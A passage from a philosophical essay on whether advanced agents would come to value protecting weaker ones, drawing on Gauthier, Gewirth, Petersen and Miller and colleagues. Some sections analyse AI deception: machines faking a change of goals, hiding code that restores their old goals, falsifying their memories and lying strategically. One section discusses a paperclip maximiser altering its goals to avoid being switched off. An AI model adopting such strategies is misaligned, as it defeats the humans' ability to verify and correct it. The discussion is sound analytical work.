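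If the Counters searched their galaxy for a million years and found nobody, they would have much less reason to fear nearby aliens. No search could rule out a simulator, but they have even less evidence about what a simulator would want.

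## From a useful policy to a value held for its own sake

If the Counters stop fearing unseen agents, they lose that reason to spare the Archivists. Other instrumental reasons can disappear in the same way. Step 7, in which agents come to hold risk reduction as a shared value, therefore requires something that turns a useful policy into a final goal.

Agents might bind themselves to cooperate so that others trust them. Selection might remove agents that neglect danger. Agents might also come to respect one another by reasoning consistently, or by reflecting on what they really want.

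### Agents that keep their agreements

Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents would become "constrained maximisers", which keep fair agreements even when they could gain by cheating, but only with agents they expect to do the same. He contrasted them with straightforward maximisers, which break an agreement whenever breaking it serves their goals.

To decide what is fair, Gauthier measured each side's concession as the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up. He thought rational bargainers would make the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose a common shield could give the Counters up to 60 units of benefit, or the Gardeners up to 40, or any mixture of the two. The fair agreement gives the Counters 30 and the Gardeners 20, so that each gives up half.

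Constraint can benefit an agent because agents are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance. If others often recognise a straightforward maximiser, they will often refuse to cooperate with it.

A version of the arming game can show how accurate those guesses have to be. Each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 4 if both arm. If only one side arms, it gets 12 and the other gets nothing. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and then both show restraint. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, it fools the other with probability *q* and then arms while the other shows restraint. In all other cases, both sides arm.

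If a fraction *r* of agents are constrained, a constrained agent's expected payoff is 4 + 6*rp* − 4(1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward agent's is 4 + 8*rq*. Constraint is therefore better only if *p*/*q* is above 2(1 + *r*)/(3*r*). The last column shows how this requirement changes if being fooled is a disaster worth −100 instead of 0.

| Share of agents that are constrained | *p*/*q* needed if being fooled is worth 0 | *p*/*q* needed if being fooled is worth −100 |
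|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 19 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 157 |

When half the agents are constrained, constraint is justified only if they recognise each other at least twice as often as cheats fool them. If being fooled is a disaster, the ratio must be about 19 to 1, so even agents who recognise each other 90% of the time must be fooled less than 5% of the time. Constraint is therefore hardest to justify where a single mistake can destroy an agent, which is the kind of danger the argument from vulnerability is about.

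The formula also takes *r* as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument can be said to work only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, not for rational agents who are all choosing how to behave. When everyone is choosing, *r* depends on what they choose. If *p*/*q* is 3 and being fooled is worth 0, constrained agents do better only if they make up more than two sevenths of the population. If nobody is constrained, the first agent to change has no one to cooperate with. Choosing a disposition is therefore an assurance game, and agents may get stuck in the equilibrium where nobody is constrained.

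Capraro and Halpern (2016) model a related possibility, in which a player thinks others may notice when he decides to switch strategies, perhaps because he looks guilty. If the rival arms when it notices and otherwise shows restraint, a guilty look works like an inspection, so a player should keep the agreement if the chance of being noticed is above the same 25%.

### Would a good disguise be enough?

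A straightforward maximiser that always looks like a constrained one gets both the benefits of cooperation and the gains from cheating. Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have reason to get better at detecting cheats, but cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding. An agent's best choice also depends on whom it is dealing with, so a machine whose intentions humans can't detect might cooperate honestly with other machines and deceive humans.

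Some agents may find it harder to hide their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public. It also describes programs by the philosopher Peter Danielson that can read each other's code before choosing. Two such programs can loop endlessly if each waits for the other's choice. Danielson still built an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copies and with programs that always cooperate, but not with programs that always defect.

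Another of his programs, a "reciprocal cooperator", does equally well against its copies and against constrained maximisers. It does better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. If the Archivists are too weak to retaliate, an agent that cooperates only when it has to would exploit them in the same way.

Readable code doesn't settle whether keeping the agreement is rational once the other side has done its part. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does on it is still irrational. Similarly, the Counters may have good reason to become treaty-keepers but no good reason to keep a treaty when the time comes.

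Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Whether or not he is right, the Counters' partners mainly need to know what the Counters will do. A machine that can't break its commitments may be a reliable partner even if a philosopher would call some of its choices irrational.

But a reliable partner doesn't necessarily share anyone else's values. Constrained Counters would still want only digits, and would protect the Gardeners only as far as their agreement required. They would have no reason to make an agreement with a civilisation that, like Hume's powerless creatures, had nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals and some people with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He did forbid bargainers from profiting from what they had already taken from each other by coercion, but it isn't clear why a strong,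 selfish agent would accept this rule.

Gauthier also hoped that people who live under fair terms would come to value their cooperation for its own sake. This is close to what step 7 requires, and it seems plausible for humans, who often grow fond of the people they work with. The thin notion of rationality doesn't imply that the Counters would do the same.

### Changing goals to win trust

An agent could also change what it wants. Bostrom allows this as an exception to goal-content integrity, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine how it might happen. They imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers fear it and might switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its goals to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. This serves its old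 goal, because it will make more paperclips with the new goals than it would if it were switched off.

The change makes sense when the machine expects to do better by its *present* goals, when it cares how others treat it, and when others can see at least part of what it wants. Machines that don't want to reveal all their code could let a program inspect it and report only their goals. Once this is possible, a machine that refuses looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that forces people to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it on themselves before a business negotiation, people would distrust anyone who didn't.

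A bad reputation might matter less to a machine that could rewrite itself. After breaking a promise, it could make itself trustworthy again, so it would lose less by cheating. Others would have to rely on what they could verify about its current goals instead of its past behavior.

This mechanism produces new final goals, which constrained maximisation does not. Suppose the Counters and the Gardeners each achieve 40 units by their own standards while they guard against each other, but would each achieve 60 if both verifiably cared about digits and forests equally. Then both should change their goals in this way. If the Gardeners also want their own civilisation to survive, the Counters could adopt the aim "that the Gardeners survive". The two would then share an agent-neutral aim, and the Counters would keep protecting the Gardeners even if the Counters themselves later became invulnerable.

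Miller and colleagues still say that their analysis does not weaken the case that such machines are dangerous. A machine that quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else does not need anyone's trust, so it can keep its original goals. A weaker machine would serve its old goals even better if it could pretend to change. It might also change sincerely but hide a program that later restores the old goals. Even a machine that does not remember doing this would have to search its own code for such a program, because its earlier self might have falsified its memory.

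Machines might also change their goals in ways that make them harder for others to live with. One that visibly enjoys revenge may deter attacks. One that would rather get nothing than accept less than 80% of a disputed sum may get 80% from an ordinary bargainer, but two machines like this will get nothing from each other.

Even complete honesty can be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it doesn't know which it faces. A machine that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal weakness. If the machine loses 100 units when the castle falls and 20 in a raid, it will lose 50 on average. A machine known to be willing to lie will lose only 20, because the attacker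 can't rely on what it says and will just raid the fields. An agent may therefore want others to trust its promises without being able to see its weaknesses.

A series of reasonable changes to an agent's goals can also end badly. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by giving equal weight to both goals. They then meet a powerful machine whose goals are to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt those goals. By their new standards, enough extra thumbtacks would make up for having no paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips.

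It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But then the thumbtack maximiser would have had less reason to trust it, because a later change could more easily remove its interest in thumbtacks. The Gardeners face the same problem. The Counters may later bargain away their concern for the Gardeners if they remain free to change their goals, but if they make that concern permanent, they give up some freedom to bargain with agents they haven't met yet.

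### Survival of those that care about surviving

Agents that neglect danger are more likely to disappear, so the ones that remain may value safety without having decided to. Selection can produce final goals in this way. Human parents usually love their children for their own sake, without working out how this helps their genes. But this love probably became common because children with loving parents were more likely to survive.

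Parents' love is mostly for their own children. Selection favours concern for others only when it helps the agent's own kind to persist, but a common defence also protects neighbours who contribute nothing.

Suppose civilisations live in clusters of ten. Each century, disasters destroy 10% of clusters without a shield and 1% of clusters with one. After ten centuries, about 35% of the unshielded clusters remain and about 90% of the shielded ones, so competition between clusters strongly favours contributing to a shield. But suppose each shielded cluster starts with nine contributors and one free rider, and the free rider's descendants keep more resources, so their population grows 2% faster per century than the contributors'. After about 11,000 years there are as many free riders as contributors, and if the shield needs contributions from most of the cluster, it soon fails.

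The outcome depends on how often disasters happen compared with how fast free riders spread. The lowest contributor can win, as it did in Huynh and colleagues' simulation of a small population. Contributors do better if they can exclude free riders from the cluster or deal mainly with one another.

Selection is also poor at producing caution about existential catastrophes, because it requires survivors whose habits differ from those of the dead. Humans may have inherited a fear of heights because some of their ancestors' relatives fell, but a species that dies out completely leaves no descendants to inherit caution. Selection therefore can't make a civilisation more cautious if that civilisation is alone and gets only one chance.

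Fierce competition might make agents' goals more alike. Miller and colleagues describe machines that need the same scarce resources, have the same technology and can't agree to limit their competition, so even a small disadvantage is fatal. A machine that spends effort on paperclips will then lose to one that puts more weight on influencing others to its own advantage. The survivors give up almost everything they originally wanted and might end up with nearly identical goals.

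This convergence would be remarkable, but the machines could be converging on goals like "that I survive" and "that I get the resources". They would then want the same kind of thing and fight over it, as Francis and Charles did over Milan. Miller and colleagues note that convergence on such rival goals would hinder cooperation. It would help only if the machines also shared a goal, such as a universe with more paperclips.

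Agents might not converge on a shared value at all. Suppose aggressive and passive agents compete for prizes worth 20 units. An aggressive agent takes the prize from a passive one, and two passive agents share it. Two aggressive agents fight, and the loser suffers damage worth 50 units. Aggressive agents do better than passive ones when aggression is rare and worse when it is common. The population settles at 40% aggressive, where both types do equally well, so selection preserves a minority of dangerous agents.

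### Do hoarders lose?

In a post about his work *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, Chris Santos-Lang disputes Bostrom's argument that advanced agents would have an instrumental reason to hoard resources. He reports running computer tournaments in which programs divided scarce resources, modelled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An advanced turn-taking strategy clearly won, and hoarding backfired against it. Santos-Lang concludes that sufficiently capable agents would not converge on hoarding. He says nobody should take the threat of harmful instrumental goals seriously until someone shows that at least one such goal passes this kind of test.

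The tournaments give some support to the idea that clever agents can learn to share. Turn-taking avoids wasteful fights, and agents with computers may find better ways to take turns than people have. But one commenter objected that the experiments seemed to use agents of similar strength. He thought a pharaoh with overwhelming power could do better by hoarding than by joining any coalition of turn-takers, and that the strongest AI might be in the same position. Another thought it naive to generalize to the real world from a limited game in which no one had found a winning harmful strategy, because a superintelligent machine could invent actions that the game left out.

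Both objections seem right. The argument from vulnerability is most in doubt when one agent can permanently remove another, and testing that case would require a different tournament. Santos-Lang's demand for evidence is also one-sided. Even if a few strategies fail to profit from harm, others might, and anyone who wants to rely on machines being harmless should also have evidence that they are.

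Santos-Lang doesn't think his results make humans safe either. People could get as large a share as anyone else by letting computers tell them when to take turns, much as a chess player could follow a chess program's advice. But they would have to give up some autonomy, and he thinks those who refuse may face an existential threat. The winning strategy may therefore be peaceful among agents that can follow it but exclude those that can't or won't.

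### Gewirth's argument from consistency

None of these routes reliably protects the weak. Alan Gewirth tried to show in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that any agent must respect all other agents, however weak, or contradict itself.

1. I act for purposes that I consider good.
2. I can't act successfully for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
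4. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
5. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes can give the same reason, so I must accept that they have the same right.

If this argument works, the Counters would have to respect the Archivists' freedom and well-being even if the Archivists could neither hurt nor help them, which the argument from vulnerability can't show by itself. The Counters would also have a reason to prevent disasters that threatened the Archivists, since Gewirth thought the right to freedom and well-being includes some help from those who can give it without comparable loss.

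The steps up to 3 closely resemble the opening of the argument from vulnerability, with well-being in place of survival. The problem starts at step 4. A chess player who wants to win needs to keep her queen. She hopes her opponent will leave it alone, but she doesn't think he ought to. Similarly, the Counters can say "we need to survive" without claiming that anyone else has a reason to let them.

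Bernard Williams similarly objected that an agent can oppose interference with its freedom, and do whatever it can to prevent it, without thinking that the interference breaks a rule others are bound by. If the agent then generalises consistently, it can conclude only that every agent has reason to protect *its own* freedom, which is the same agent-relative pattern as before. Alasdair MacIntyre added that claims of right make sense only where people already have rules about rights. He compared claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society without money.

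Gewirth's defenders reply that he doesn't need to prove that rights exist, because he is describing what agents are committed to from their own point of view. They argue that if I refuse to say that others ought to leave my freedom alone, then I accept that others may take it away, and I can't accept this while insisting that I *must* have my freedom.

This reply depends on an ambiguity in "may". A chess player accepts that her opponent may take her queen, in the sense that the rules allow it, but she isn't content to let it happen. Similarly, an agent that thinks only about strategy, never about permission, can want its freedom as strongly as possible while taking no position on rights.

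Gewirth's argument could still apply to agents that make moral claims on each other. If the Gardeners denounce the Counters for attacking them, and say that nobody should destroy a civilisation merely because it is in the way, they can't consistently burn the Archivists' library for the same reason. But the Counters could avoid the argument by never making moral complaints, and an agent that is rational only in the thin sense can complain insincerely if complaining works.

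### Learning what to want

It seems a coherent agent could have terrible goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore doesn't rely on coherence alone. He argues that a superintelligent machine with a complex goal would have to work out what its goal is, and that doing so might lead it to respect the goals of others.

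An order to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long and can't hold any paper, or if it exists only in a computer simulation. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to fill in the details. The answers make a big difference to us. If a paperclip counts only when somebody might use it to clip paper, a machine that turned all the paper and people into paperclips would fail at its goal.

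An agent needs a standard to tell whether it has learned something correctly, so if it learns a *final* goal, that standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen answers that agents can use coherence as the standard, adjusting their goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any one of them as fixed. He compares this to the way Scrooge comes to prefer company to money. Working out what "happiness" meant was a large part of Scrooge's change. The idea was too vague to have guided him, which is a reason to doubt that he always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it.

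A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, which makes her seem more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

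For a machine that can copy and rewrite itself, there may be no sharp difference between its future self and a successor that carries on its project. Petersen argues that the machine should see its relation to its designers in the same way. They aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so what they wanted is relevant to what it should want. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore be led towards making useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted to destroy everyone, the machine will notice that she too inherited and learned her goals from others. It ends up trying to reconcile the goals of many people, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

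Petersen calls this the best story he can construct, but he gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, because that outcome depends on several claims all being true.

The step back to earlier agents seems to be the least secure of these claims, but a critic can resist the conclusion without completely rejecting that step. Knowing why your makers wanted something can help you interpret it without giving you a reason to want whatever else they wanted. Many people give up their family's religion even though they understand why their ancestors hoped they would keep it. A machine could also reach coherence by discarding the goals that conflict with its own, and coherence by itself doesn't determine how much weight a stranger's goals should get.

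The argument is weaker still between civilisations that arose separately. The Archivists might consult their ancestors' wishes to decide what counts as a song, but no chain of makers and successors connects them to the Gardeners. Petersen suggests there is no sharp line between one chain and another while agents are still working out their goals. That might lead the Archivists to take an interest in what the Gardeners want, but it doesn't show that they would have to.

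Petersen himself sees a more basic gap in that some goals may be simple enough to need no learning. Programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, and the machine could then make as many as possible without learning what paperclips are for. He suggests that a goal this simple might be unable to support real intelligence, but he isn't confident, and he admits that if it can, we would still be in serious trouble. The Counters have a goal of this kind. A few lines of code define the digits of pi exactly, so the Counters can know everything about what they want without consulting anyone.
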